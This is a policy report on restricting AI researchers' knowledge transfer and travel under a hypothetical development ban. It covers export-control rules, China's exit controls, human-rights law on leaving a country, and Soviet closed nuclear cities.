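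Australia moved closer to the American rule in 2024. Since that September, people have needed a permit to supply many foreigners in Australia with technology on the country's defence and strategic goods list. Criminal penalties of up to ten years in prison took effect in March 2025. The law exempts fundamental research and the citizens and permanent residents of 25 listed countries, with separate arrangements for the United States and Britain.

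| Country | When officials intervene | Main test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Before a company shares controlled technology | Latest citizenship or permanent residency |
| Britain | Before a person starts study or research | Nationality, then the individual application |
| Japan | Before someone shares controlled technology | Foreign residence, employment, money or instructions |
| Australia | Before someone shares controlled technology | Citizenship or permanent residency |

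Britain's method would suit a ban if the state wanted to control teaching, because officials can consider a doctoral project before the student learns anything. The other three apply to particular technology, so they would work better for a company's secret training methods than for general skill in machine learning.

### The UN limits on teaching

In 2006, UN Security Council Resolution 1737 called on states to prevent specialised teaching or training of Iranian nationals in subjects that would contribute to Iran's sensitive nuclear activities or its development of missiles for nuclear weapons. This provision lapsed in 2016 under the nuclear agreement with Iran. It returned in September 2025 after Britain, France and Germany triggered the restoration of earlier sanctions, although Russia and China disputed that step.

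The rule for North Korea is stronger. In 2009 the Security Council called on states to prevent similar teaching of North Koreans, and in 2016 Resolution 2270 required them to. The resolution names advanced physics, nuclear and aerospace engineering, and "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences". A later resolution added subjects such as advanced materials science and electrical engineering.

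Governments still have to decide which courses and people to exclude. The Netherlands barred Iranians without an exemption from certain master's courses and nuclear sites. The Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2012 that the state had not adequately justified this difference in treatment by nationality. The UN had told states to prevent a particular kind of training, but the court did not accept that this required such a broad exclusion. A European government that enforced an AI ban by nationality could face the same objection.

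Universities may also exclude more people than the law requires. In 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst announced that it would stop admitting Iranians to some science and engineering programmes, citing American sanctions. It reversed the decision within weeks after protests and advice from the State Department. Machine learning would be even harder to restrict, because the same course may prepare students for both medical research and frontier AI.

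### Adapting these rules to a ban

A nationality rule would miss much of the hypothetical register because it leaves citizens free to do prohibited work. If only a third of the 4,000 or so people at American companies were citizens or green-card holders, more than 1,300 could still teach one another prohibited methods. A ban would need a domestic rule against sharing those methods with anyone, alongside any rule for foreigners.

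Nationality controls would be more useful for limiting the transfer of expertise to states that had not joined the ban. But the list of restricted countries would have to change. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would lead the treaty, so Chinese citizens, the main concern of current American policy, would come from a party state. Citizens of a smaller country outside the treaty might need a licence instead. The two governments could keep their existing security controls, but those controls would protect national secrets rather than enforce the ban.

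Citizenship is also an unreliable guide to where someone will take their knowledge. An American might accept a job in a non-party state, while a citizen of that state might want to stay in California permanently. Japan's tests are more relevant because they consider who employs, pays or instructs a person. An agency could apply similar tests to both citizens and foreigners doing controlled research, looking for links to companies or governments outside the ban.

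BIS controls some access to computing power based on where the company using it is headquartered, not the nationality of the engineer who runs the program. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A ban could apply the same test to companies based in non-party states, although a hidden project would probably rent chips through a company based elsewhere.

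The UN rule for North Korea requires states to prevent the specified teaching both on their own territory and by their own nationals, so a professor can't avoid it by giving the course abroad. A similar rule for AI would let a party state prosecute a citizen who trained a forbidden team in a non-party state. It would be hard to enforce against lessons given by private video call, and a citizen who never returned home might be out of reach.

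Extending that duty to every country would probably take another binding Security Council resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. A veto could also end monitoring. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, though the sanctions remained in force.

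## Restricting travel and emigration

A state that forbids its citizens from helping an AI project abroad can usually punish them only if they come home. If officials doubt that a researcher will return, they may decide to act before the researcher leaves.

The mildest measure is travel reporting, in which people tell an agency or employer where they are going and when. The trip doesn't need approval, but officials enforcing a development ban might notice that three former members of one training team were flying to the same city. Under prior approval, people must wait for permission, which an official can refuse. Under passport holding, an employer or agency also keeps the person's passport between trips. Under an exit ban, border officers have instructions to turn a named person back.

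In practice, an employer holding an engineer's passport can be more restrictive than a formal travel ban. A lawyer can challenge a formal ban because it is a decision made by an identifiable authority on a legal basis. An engineer whose employer holds their passport may have no decision to challenge, and can get the passport back only by asking the people who took it.

### China's controls since 2025

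China has used all four measures on AI specialists in less than two years. The government has published the text of only one of its new rules. The rest of the evidence comes from press reports, most of which cite unnamed people. The main reports appeared in the Wall Street Journal, the Financial Times and Bloomberg.

| Date | Measure | People affected | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice not to visit the United States | Leading AI founders and researchers | Wall Street Journal |
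| Probably March 2025 | Staff hand in their passports | DeepSeek employees | Press reports |
| March 2026 | Ban on leaving during an investigation | Two co-founders of the AI company Manus | Financial Times |
| By May 2026 | Approval before foreign trips | Selected people at private AI firms | Bloomberg |
| 15 September 2026 | Exit bans for breaking technology-trade rules | Any Chinese citizen | State Council Order 841 |
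| By 28 September 2026 | Approval for relatives' trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Bloomberg |

The date of the DeepSeek measure is uncertain. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* dates it to March 2026, but also says it came shortly after the company's R1 model attracted attention. R1 came out in January 2025, so March 2025 is more likely. Companies reportedly justified collecting passports by saying that the work might expose staff to state or commercial secrets. Some presented the measure as company policy and others as government guidance.

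Bloomberg reported a wider and more formal system on 26 May 2026. According to the Bloomberg text in ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), government agencies had told certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies to get approval before travelling abroad. Some private-sector engineers had previously needed only to report their plans. Officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just for their rank or employer. Ghosh's *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) noted that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, added that researchers at several private firms were handing in their passports. But the Bloomberg text in ThePrint mentions passport holding only at state-owned firms, so the evidence that the practice has spread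 beyond DeepSeek is weak.

In the Manus case, the Chinese authorities investigated particular people. Manus began in China and moved to Singapore, and the American company Meta agreed to buy it for about $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing demanded that Meta undo the purchase. By then the authorities had stopped two of the founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the wider approval system was not necessarily connected to the case.

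In September the controls extended to the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives, who now needed approval even for short trips, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026). The measure was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether it applied to every restricted expert's family. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) reported that, according to two of Bloomberg's sources, agencies had already informed several specialists, and that officials planned to lengthen the list over time. Such a rule helps a government because an expert whose family stays behind has a strong reason to return.

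### What Order 841 permits

Order 841 of the State Council, China's cabinet, took effect on 15 September 2026 and lets the commerce ministry or another central department forbid some citizens to leave the country. Under Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the power covers citizens who have violated rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Article 6 requires the department to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for the decision, and how to seek redress. Most of the order's 19 articles concern other matters, such as visa agents and safety warnings for tourists.

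Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not stop a person solely because of their occupation or employer. If so, the order gives officials no power over a DeepSeek engineer who has broken no rule. The approvals that Bloomberg described are instead based on the person's importance, and none of Bloomberg's sources mentioned a violation. Article 4 doesn't mention relatives.

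The protections in the text have large gaps. Article 4 limits bans on other grounds to between six months and three years, but Zhou (2026) points out in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that bans on the technology ground have no fixed limit. That ground also requires only a possible danger. Officials can withhold the written reasons for a ban if giving them might affect national security, which is probably the ground on which they would restrict an AI researcher.

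CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), an analysis by a Japanese export-control organisation, reads the order more broadly, as a clear basis for exit bans on anyone whose departure might threaten national security, whether or not they have violated a particular rule. The wording of Article 4 favours Song and Guan's narrower reading. But Article 12 of the Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, already grants a power close to the one CISTEC describes. It lets central departments stop a citizen from leaving if they "may endanger national security or interests", with no violation required. This wider power remains in place alongside the new, conditional one in Order 841.

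Landinfo's *Kina* (2025), a report by Norway's country-information service, describes a case in which the older power was used. Security officers took a human-rights lawyer's boarding pass at passport control as the lawyer was leaving for Japan to visit a daughter. They cited the national-security clause and refused to name the officials responsible. The report also cites The Economist's count of more than 54,000 exit bans in 2024, up from about 24,000 in 2023. Nearly all the published cases came from civil disputes, often over debt, so the figures are weak evidence about AI experts.

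The travel limits set by Chinese employers are more relevant to an AI agency. Employers once reserved these limits mainly for staff who handled sensitive information or large sums of money, but they have since refused trips to nursery staff, primary-school teachers and nurses, some of whom only wanted a holiday. Liu Dongshu, a Hong Kong academic cited by Landinfo, thinks that many such refusals come from junior officials who have no clear order from Beijing but see refusing as the safest choice. Officials may be blamed if someone they allowed to travel defects, but they are unlikely to be disciplined for refusing a holiday. Staff who decided on travel requests under a development ban would have the same reason to refuse.

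Song and Guan, writing about public officials, distinguish an employer's internal approval from an exit ban. Breaking an internal rule is generally a workplace matter, and border officers stop only people whom a competent authority has formally restricted. The distinction would help a researcher who still had a passport and was willing to lose their job.

The Chinese government says the order targets illegal cross-border activity, not ordinary travellers, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials can define security offences vaguely and adjust them easily, so outsiders will have to wait for actual cases. Hamamoto (2026), in *China Will Restrict Exit for Technology Cases from September 15*,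 found no implementing rules and no reported case by 6 November. Bans imposed without notice might never become public, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that officials have not used the power.

Another part of Article 4 applies to people who commit illegal acts abroad that harm national security, and bans them from leaving again for six months to three years after they return. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) objects that the process involves no court, charge or defence, and that people learn of the decision only after they return. Officials could conceivably use this provision against a researcher who had advised a foreign laboratory.

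If China joined a development ban, these controls could defeat one of the safeguards in the MIRI draft treaty, its offer of asylum to informants. A researcher who needs permission to leave the country cannot easily accept that offer, and it would be almost useless if the controls also covered the researcher's spouse and children.

### The right to leave a country

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. A state may restrict this right if the restriction has a basis in law, is necessary to protect national security, public order, public health, morals or the rights of others, and is consistent with the other rights in the treaty. The United States ratified the covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, so Article 12 does not bind China as it binds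 the states that have.

Economic advantage is not among the aims Article 12 permits. A government that stopped engineers from leaving to help its companies catch up with foreign rivals would have difficulty satisfying the article unless it could show a real connection to national security. Preventing anyone from building a system that might kill large numbers of people would easily qualify as a permitted aim.

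The Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the covenant, explained the test in its General Comment 27 of 1999. A restriction must be suitable for its purpose, the least intrusive measure that could achieve it, and proportionate to the interest it protects. The law must use precise criteria and may not give officials unlimited discretion. The committee also said that a state fails the test if it prevents people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets, which is the closest case it considered to that of an AI expert.

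By using the word "merely", the committee left room for stopping someone on evidence of what they intended to do, but not solely because of what they knew. A register of AI experts that automatically triggered an exit ban would not meet that standard. Many people on it would not even know state secrets in the usual sense, because much of what they know belongs to a company or is simply skill.

General Comment 27 also lists practices that the committee regards as obstacles to leaving a country, including requiring a supporting statement from an employer, unreasonably delaying travel documents, demanding a deposit against the person's return, and stopping family members from travelling together. China's reported controls resemble at least two of these practices. The comment is not itself binding, but courts and governments treat it as an authoritative reading of the covenant.

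The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on travel restrictions for scientists and officers who knew secrets. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), the applicant had worked on rocket and space equipment for a state company and had promised in writing to protect secrets. After he resigned in 1996, officials refused him a passport for foreign travel for five years. The court found that this violated his freedom to leave the country under Protocol No. 4 to the European Convention on Human Rights.

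The judges' main reason was that a ban on private trips no longer did much to protect secrets. The Soviet Union had combined exit controls with censorship of letters and limits on meeting foreigners. By the 1990s Russians could write, telephone and meet foreign visitors freely, so someone who wanted to betray a secret did not need to go abroad. Russia had also promised to abolish the restriction when it joined the Council of Europe in 1996.

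In *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), the authorities had also refused a foreign-travel passport to a former officer at the Baikonur space launch site for five years after he left the service. The government argued that he had accepted the limit in his contract. The court was not persuaded that his signature made the restriction necessary, and again found a violation. A similar clause in an AI company's employment contract would therefore do little to help a European government defend a travel restriction.

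The rulings are limited as precedents. Both concerned private travel by people who had left secret work, and neither government showed that the man planned to disclose anything. An engineer still in secret work who had accepted a job with a foreign weapons programme would have a much weaker claim. Britain has also never ratified Protocol No. 4, and Russia left the European human-rights system in 2022.

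### Passports as an exit control in the United States

US citizens don't need an exit permit, but they generally need a valid passport to leave the country lawfully. An official who can refuse a passport can therefore stop most of them from leaving.

In early 1952 the State Department refused a passport to Linus Pauling, a Caltech chemist who wanted to attend a Royal Society meeting in London on the structure of proteins. Officials suspected him of communist sympathies, which he denied, and told him that the trip would not be in the country's best interests. Pauling's research wasn't secret, and the purpose of the meeting was to discuss it.

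It is doubtful that the refusal cost Pauling the discovery of the structure of DNA, though some writers have suggested it did because he might have seen Rosalind Franklin's X-ray photographs in London. The department gave him a limited passport that summer, and he visited England without going to Franklin's laboratory. Early in 1953 he proposed a structure with three strands, which was wrong. The refusal more clearly embarrassed the government. In 1954 Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and officials let him travel to Stockholm to collect it.

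The Supreme Court limited the State Department's power to refuse passports in *Kent v. Dulles* (1958). The department had refused them to the artist Rockwell Kent and the psychiatrist Walter Briehl because of their alleged communist beliefs and connections. By five votes to four, the justices held that the right to travel is part of the liberty that the Fifth Amendment protects, and that Congress had not authorised the department to refuse passports on those grounds. They did not decide whether Congress could authorise it. In *Aptheker v. Secretary of State* (1964), the court struck down a law that made it a crime for members of communist organisations to apply for or use a passport. Among other faults, the law took no account of why people were travelling or where they were going. A statute that took away the passport of every registered AI expert would have the same defect.

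*Haig v. Agee* (1981) gave the government more discretion to restrict travel. Philip Agee, a former CIA officer, had campaigned abroad to expose the agency's officers and sources. The State Department revoked his passport, and the Supreme Court upheld the revocation 7–2. The majority relied on Agee's conduct and the danger it created for others, rather than on his opinions or former job.

The three cases suggest that American courts would let the government revoke an engineer's passport if it could show that the engineer was actively helping a forbidden project abroad. They would be much less likely to allow revoking the passports of everyone who had once trained a large model. The Supreme Court has also upheld limits on destinations. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), it allowed the State Department to refuse passports for travel to Cuba, a restriction that applied to citizens regardless of their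 beliefs.

The government already controls some travel through security clearances. Under a directive that took effect in 2017, clearance holders must normally submit private foreign trips for approval. A holder who ignores a refusal may lose the clearance and the job, but border officers won't stop them from leaving. Holders can also give up secret work and travel freely, so this system is milder than a passport ban.

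Hamamoto, whose company sells export-control software, compares Order 841 with American and Japanese export rules and finds that only China controls whether people who hold technology can leave. That is broadly right for citizens, but American immigration regulations still allow officers to stop foreigners from leaving if they have national-defence information and seem likely to disclose it. The United States once used departure controls on a rocket scientist and came to regret the results.

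### Qian Xuesen's five years in Los Angeles

Qian Xuesen came to the United States from China on a scholarship in 1935. At Caltech he became one of the country's leading experts on rockets and high-speed flight, and he helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military during the Second World War, and in 1945 he went to Germany to question captured rocket scientists. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

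In June 1950 the FBI accused Qian of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, and the government withdrew his clearance. He denied it. Unable to continue much of his work, he prepared to return to China with his family. Customs officers seized his luggage, including a large collection of papers, and immigration officers detained him for about two weeks. The authorities then ordered his deportation as a communist but also forbade him to leave. For most of the next five years he had to stay within Los Angeles County under government surveillance.

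Officials reasoned in part that Qian's military knowledge would go out of date. The United States let him go in 1955, during negotiations in which China released captured American airmen, and he sailed in September. The next year he became head of China's first missile research institute, and he later led much of the country's missile and space programme. China tested a missile with a live nuclear warhead in 1966 and launched its first satellite in 1970.

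Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had tried to keep Qian in the country, later called the government's treatment of Qian "the stupidest thing this country ever did". Kimball believed that Qian was not a communist and that the government had forced him to leave. Qian, who had applied for US citizenship, went on to build missiles for a rival country.

Qian's case is good evidence that restraint can turn an expert against the state that imposes it, but it does not isolate the effect of the exit ban. Qian had already been accused, lost his clearance and decided to leave before the government stopped him. If it had let him sail in 1950, China would have had his help five years sooner. The delay may have achieved something, especially as American missile technology advanced quickly in those years. Qian was also not the only source of China's progress, since the Soviet Union supplied missiles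 and training in the late 1950s and other scientists returned from abroad.

The five years also did not make Qian less useful to China. China needed someone who could organise a research programme, train engineers and judge which designs were worth pursuing, and these abilities don't go out of date as classified specifications do. During his confinement Qian wrote *Engineering Cybernetics*, an influential book on automatic control, which is central to guiding missiles. An AI expert's judgement about large training runs may stay useful in the same way. An exit ban would have to last a very long time to remove that value, and the expert could grow more resentful throughout.

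### One engineer and a sick parent

Suppose a development ban is in force, and a former pretraining engineer who now writes software for a bank asks to spend a month abroad with a sick parent. The parent lives in a country that has not joined the ban, where a company is recruiting people to build a frontier model. The engineer has no known contact with the company. An official at the agency wants to refuse the request.

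The official's aim is legitimate if it really is to stop people from building the banned model. Keeping skilled workers at home to help the economy would be a different aim, and the agency should have to state which one it is pursuing.

It is harder to tell whether refusing this trip would achieve anything. The engineer could answer the company's questions by video from home. Going abroad would make longer cooperation easier and put the engineer beyond the reach of the home police, but someone who intended to disappear into a hidden project might equally do so at home. The official can say only that the engineer is able to help the company, as is everyone else on the register.

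A general travel ban would mostly stop harmless trips. If the 5,000 people on the hypothetical register each took two foreign trips a year, and five of those 10,000 trips were to join a forbidden project, the ban would stop 1,999 harmless trips for each harmful one. It might not stop those five people either, since someone willing to break a law against building superintelligence may also be willing to cross a border illegally.

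Several measures are milder than a travel ban. The agency could require engineers to give two weeks' notice of their destination and return date, and could interview them before and after the trip. If each case took an hour, 10,000 trips would occupy about six full-time officers, so the agency could afford such a system. Legislators could make it a crime to work on a forbidden project anywhere in the world, which would give engineers a reason to refuse offers of such work. The agency could let an engineer visit a parent abroad but forbid contact with an AI company there. Anyone still doing controlled research could leave work devices at home.

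These milder measures would not stop a determined defector, but refusing permission to leave would not stop that person from helping remotely either. The agency has to compare the exit ban with the best milder alternative, and the ban adds less over that alternative than it would over doing nothing. On these facts, the agency should let the engineer leave.

An exit restriction would be much easier to defend if the engineer had signed a contract with the company, received a large payment and sold the family home, particularly if a judge had approved the restriction. An official could then point to a particular project and a likely offence, and stopping the departure would keep the engineer available for questioning. Even then, the agency might need only to prevent travel to one country, though an engineer who could travel elsewhere might continue the journey from there.

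The length of a travel restriction needs its own justification. In *Riener v. Bulgaria* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights found that the authorities had wrongly kept a woman from leaving the country for years over a tax debt, without properly reconsidering whether the restriction was still justified. An AI agency could start with a hold of a few weeks and be required to produce new evidence for each extension. A restriction that lasted as long as an open-ended treaty would be much harder to justify. Article 4 of Order 841 has the same problem because it sets no time limit for technology cases.

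If an engineer who wants to visit a sick parent has a spouse and children, the agency might be tempted to let the engineer travel only if the family stays behind. This would probably reduce the risk of defection, but it would restrict people who have neither the knowledge nor the intention that the ban is meant to control, and it would be very difficult to justify under Article 12.

### Whether extinction risk changes the balance

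Supporters of strict controls can object that this analysis treats a forbidden AI project like an ordinary leak. Human-rights courts developed their tests in cases about rocket parts, debts and spies. If superintelligence could kill everyone, a tiny reduction in that risk would matter more than a large inconvenience to a few thousand people.

With about 8 billion people alive, raising the chance of extinction by one in a million is equivalent to 8,000 expected deaths, before counting future generations. If one expert's departure raised the risk that much, a state would have a good reason to keep the expert at home. Even if reporting rules and criminal law removed 90 per cent of the extra risk, the remainder would still represent 800 expected deaths. Losing foreign travel, even for a lifetime, seems a small harm by comparison.

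Letting the wrong researcher leave could also lead to human extinction, which nobody could reverse. If the state wrongly keeps someone at home, a court can compensate them or at least let them travel later. Officials may also have no chance to learn from experience, because one successful project might be enough to cause extinction. On this view, waiting for proof that a particular engineer intends to defect is a risk that no government should take.

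The best answer to this argument is that people can send knowledge abroad without leaving the country. The judges in *Bartik* made this point about telephones and letters, and it applies even more strongly to AI because engineers routinely run training jobs on chips in distant data centres. Someone in California can read the log of a run on another continent and tell the team which setting to change.

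To close that route, a state would need to monitor calls, messages and code as well as passports. The extinction argument would seem to justify this too, and then watching relatives and friends who might carry a message, with no natural stopping point. The Soviet exit controls made some sense as part of a system that also supervised contact with foreigners. A government that copied only the exit controls would get much less protection.

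The reply only partly defeats the argument. Advice by video is no substitute for years of full-time work beside a team, and home authorities can't question or search an expert who has emigrated to a non-party state. A job abroad is therefore more worrying than a visit or a conference. But the 800 expected deaths in the example depend on the assumption that the exit ban lowers the risk, and it might raise it. Qian's treatment helped drive him into a rival's programme, and families who can't leave can't accept asylum after reporting a secret project. Controls may also persuade engineers to emigrate before the restrictions reach them, as Bloomberg suggested of China's. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in risk, so an official can't use the calculation to tell whether a general exit ban would save 800 lives or cause 800 more deaths.

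Governments might try to avoid the ordinary legal test by declaring an emergency. Article 4 of the covenant lets a state suspend some rights, including the right to leave, during a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The situation must strictly require the measures, and the Human Rights Committee has said that they must be exceptional and temporary. A state might meet those conditions for a few weeks after discovering that a team close to finishing a forbidden system was trying to flee. It would have far more trouble meeting them for a halt that its drafters expect to last for decades.

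## Concentrating experts in closed sites: the Soviet nuclear cities

A closed site restricts experts more tightly than an exit ban, which only keeps them in the country. It keeps them inside a fence, where the state can also control their visitors, letters and telephone calls. The Soviet Union housed its nuclear weapons staff in closed towns for more than 40 years, and Russia still keeps the towns closed. Their residents are the fullest example of a watched technical class, a group of people whom the state permanently monitors because of what they know.

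### Ten towns missing from the map

The Soviet government founded ten closed nuclear cities between 1946 and 1957, most of them in the forests of the Urals and western Siberia. Some designed or assembled warheads, and others made plutonium or enriched uranium. About 600,000 people lived or worked in them when the Soviet Union collapsed, according to NTI's *Russia's Ten Nuclear Cities*. Russia also has closed towns for other military purposes. *Atomized urbanism* (Siddiqi 2021) counts 38 closed towns of all kinds in 2019.

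The cities did not appear on maps. Officials gave each one a postal number and the name of another town, sometimes hundreds of kilometres away. Sarov, the main weapons design centre, was called Arzamas-16. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Soviet Closed Cities* (2017) recounts that the city had briefly been Arzamas-60, until the authorities worried that the number might reveal its distance from Arzamas in kilometres.

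Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* gives the fullest description of the security rules. Double fences enclosed 232 square kilometres at Sarov, and more fences and armed guards surrounded the laboratories and factories inside. In the zone outside the perimeter, residents needed permits, and outsiders could not stay overnight or pick mushrooms.

Communist Party bodies controlled recruitment. People already in the programme recommended candidates, and the secret police (the KGB from 1954) investigated them. New residents promised not to reveal the names of nearby rivers or the route to the city. Censors read all their letters, and the rules forbade personal telephone calls to the outside world.

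At first residents could leave only on business or, rarely, for medical treatment or a family emergency. By 1954 managers could let some workers take holidays elsewhere, but paid a bonus of half a month's salary to those who stayed. In 1957 every resident received a pass that let them leave for a day at any time. Bukharin relies heavily on Soviet decrees and memoirs by senior staff. The decrees are good evidence of what officials ordered, but weaker evidence of how strictly guards enforced those orders.

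The controls also applied to people with no scientific knowledge. About 10,000 prisoners built the first settlement at Sarov, and the government then made most of them settle in the remote Far East so that they could not describe the site (Rindzevičiūtė, 2025, *The politics of nuclear cultural heritage in a closed city*). Nadezhda Kutepova, who grew up in Ozersk, a plutonium city in the Urals, remembers her parents telling her never to say where she came from, and her birth certificate gave a false birthplace (Gateway to Russia, *5 facts about closed towns in the USSR & Russia*).

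### Better pay and fuller shops

The historian Kate Brown's 2013 book *Plutopia* compares Ozersk with Richland, the town that served the American plutonium plant at Hanford. Brown wrote that residents of both "gave up their civil and biological rights for consumer rights". By biological rights she means the right to live free of contamination. In a 2017 Carnegie Council interview, also titled *Plutopia*, she said that Ozersk workers earned about 30 per cent more than other workers in the area. They had good housing, schools with highly qualified teachers, and shops stocked like those for the leadership in Moscow.

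Scientists at Sarov also lived well. The physicist Lev Altshuler recalled that "all material questions were removed", in a passage from David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The book is valuable for scientists' own accounts, but Siddiqi points out that Holloway wrote it without access to the archives and missed some important details.

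The benefits were uneven. Ozersk had poor housing and widespread alcoholism until after Stalin's death in 1953. At Sarov, leading scientists received apartments and summer houses in Moscow, but ordinary engineers did not. Rindzevičiūtė reports that some prominent scientists left Sarov because they would otherwise have lost their right to live in Moscow.

Many people could not get these jobs. Brown found that security officials at Ozersk treated the local Muslim minorities, Bashkirs and Tatars, as a threat, and that Richland had no African American residents until 1951. Soviet managers gave much of the most radioactive work to soldiers and prisoners, who did not share the privileges.

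Former staff have mostly described the cities with pride. Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company, published many of their memories in 2015, but Rindzevičiūtė thinks that the contributors or their editors probably censored these accounts. The accounts rarely mention the people whom uranium mining and bomb tests harmed. Such memoirs are useful sources on daily life, but they can't be used to measure how many residents privately resented the controls.

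### What the fences kept secret

The fences hid some things much better than others. The table summarises Bukharin's account of what American intelligence had learned by the mid-1960s.

| Soviet secret | What the Americans knew | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the plants | Every centre that made plutonium or enriched uranium | Aerial and satellite photographs |
| Bomb designs | Many of the important ones tested up to 1962 | Radioactive debris from tests |
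| Output of enriched uranium | A very uncertain estimate | Photographs and electricity supply |
| Use of gas centrifuges, a more efficient way to enrich uranium | Almost nothing | None |

A full industrial centrifuge plant was already running at Novouralsk in 1964, when American analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium with centrifuges.

Most of the known human leaks came from people who had left the programme. German and Austrian scientists had worked on it after the war. Soviet officials kept the Germans away from direct weapons work and made them wait two years before going home, but the Germans still gave the West much of its early information about the programme. One of them, Heinz Barwich, later defected. A former construction worker at another plutonium city described the site to the CIA, according to the National Security Archive.

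The Austrian engineer Gernot Zippe returned home from the Soviet Union and patented a centrifuge design in the West. Soviet managers considered the design stolen but said nothing, because a complaint would have revealed that they were using centrifuges. Although the design had left with Zippe, its industrial use in the Soviet Union stayed secret for about 30 years.

Bukharin mentions only one leak from a permanent worker in the programme, a technician whom the KGB caught in 1967. The KGB had reason to advertise its successes, and undetected spies may be missing from the records. Still, isolation seems to have worked fairly well on people who stayed inside, though it meant controlling almost everything they did.

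The centrifuge plant shows that a government can change the technology inside a known building without a rival noticing for years. Foreign inspectors checking compliance with a development ban would have the same difficulty with a closed AI site unless they could go inside and talk freely to the staff.

Secrecy also protected managers from scrutiny. The plant at Ozersk poured radioactive waste into the Techa River for about three years without telling the villagers who drank from it. Brown estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 people worked at the Soviet and American plutonium plants over four decades. She found one Soviet whistleblower, a KGB agent, and none at the American plant at Hanford before the 1980s. Hanford's workers didn't live under Stalinist terror, but secrecy rules and dependence on one employer for both a job and a house probably discouraged them from speaking out, and would do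 the same at an AI site. A ban that moved researchers into closed towns would therefore get fewer of the whistleblowers it depends on.

### Sakharov at the Installation

The physicist Andrei Sakharov joined the Soviet hydrogen bomb project in 1948 and later wrote that "nobody bothered to ask my consent". In 1950 he moved to Sarov, which its physicists called the Installation. His family received half of a comfortable cottage and he earned an enormous salary, according to sakharov.space's *«The Installation» and The Hydrogen Bomb*. Until 1953 he could see columns of prisoners and guard dogs pass the windows every morning.

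His value to the project gave him unusual freedom. In 1948 he refused to join the Communist Party and told a KGB general that he condemned the arrests of innocent people, statements that could have ruined someone less useful.

The project also protected physics. In 1952 a naval newspaper attacked Einstein's theories as hostile to Marxism. Similar campaigns had already crippled Soviet genetics. Sakharov and ten colleagues explained in a letter to Lavrenty Beria, the former secret-police chief who ran the atomic programme, that atomic technology depended on Einstein's theories. The purge they feared did not happen. Istvan Hargittai, who compares Sarov with Los Alamos, adds that weapons work shielded Jewish physicists during the antisemitic campaigns of Stalin's last years.

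Holloway describes physics as a "sphere of relative autonomy" in Soviet society. Lyons, reviewing *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought Holloway overrated the physicists' independence. The letter to Beria gives some support to both views, because the physicists successfully defended their science but did so by reminding a dangerous patron that he needed them.

The scientists did excellent work despite their isolation. The Soviet Union tested a hydrogen bomb based on Sakharov's ideas in August 1953. But secrecy made ordinary jobs harder. Many scientists at Sarov did not know that their research had contributed to a bomb. A former manager at Ozersk recalled sending boxes of plutonium paste to the next plant without knowing how much plutonium was in them, and said that the secrecy often threatened workers' safety.

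Sakharov was loyal for years. He believed that he was making his country strong enough to prevent another war, and he later admitted that he had ignored much of what he knew about Stalin's crimes because he had put so much of himself into the work. His open opposition grew slowly, and in 1961 he argued with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev about nuclear testing. The authorities kept him from attending the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

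In 1967 Sakharov wrote to the Soviet leadership in defence of imprisoned dissidents. His ministry cut his pay by nearly half and demoted him, according to *Sakharov: Years in Exile*, a magazine extract from his memoirs. The next year he wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation with the West. The head of the KGB asked Yuli Khariton, Sarov's scientific director, to make him withdraw it. Sakharov refused, a Dutch newspaper published the essay, and he lost his access to secret work.

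The responsible minister told Sakharov that he had "enjoyed the same privileges" that he criticised. The state had evidently expected him to be grateful for his cottage and salary. Sakharov explained that helping to build the hydrogen bomb, and what he knew about nuclear war, had made him feel responsible for speaking out. In 1980 the government stripped him of his awards and banished him from Moscow to Gorky, where he remained until 1986.

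Sakharov's case shows that isolation and privilege can fail to secure an expert's loyalty, but not how often they fail. He had a world-class reputation and access to the country's leaders. One Sarov veteran praised the city's residents for holding no public protests even in the late 1980s, when protest had become much safer. In *Patriotic Work*, a review of the memoirs, Perutz stresses that Sakharov spent 20 years absorbed in weapons research, which Sakharov called a theoretician's paradise. For most of that time, the work probably did more than the cottage to keep him there.

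### When the state stopped paying

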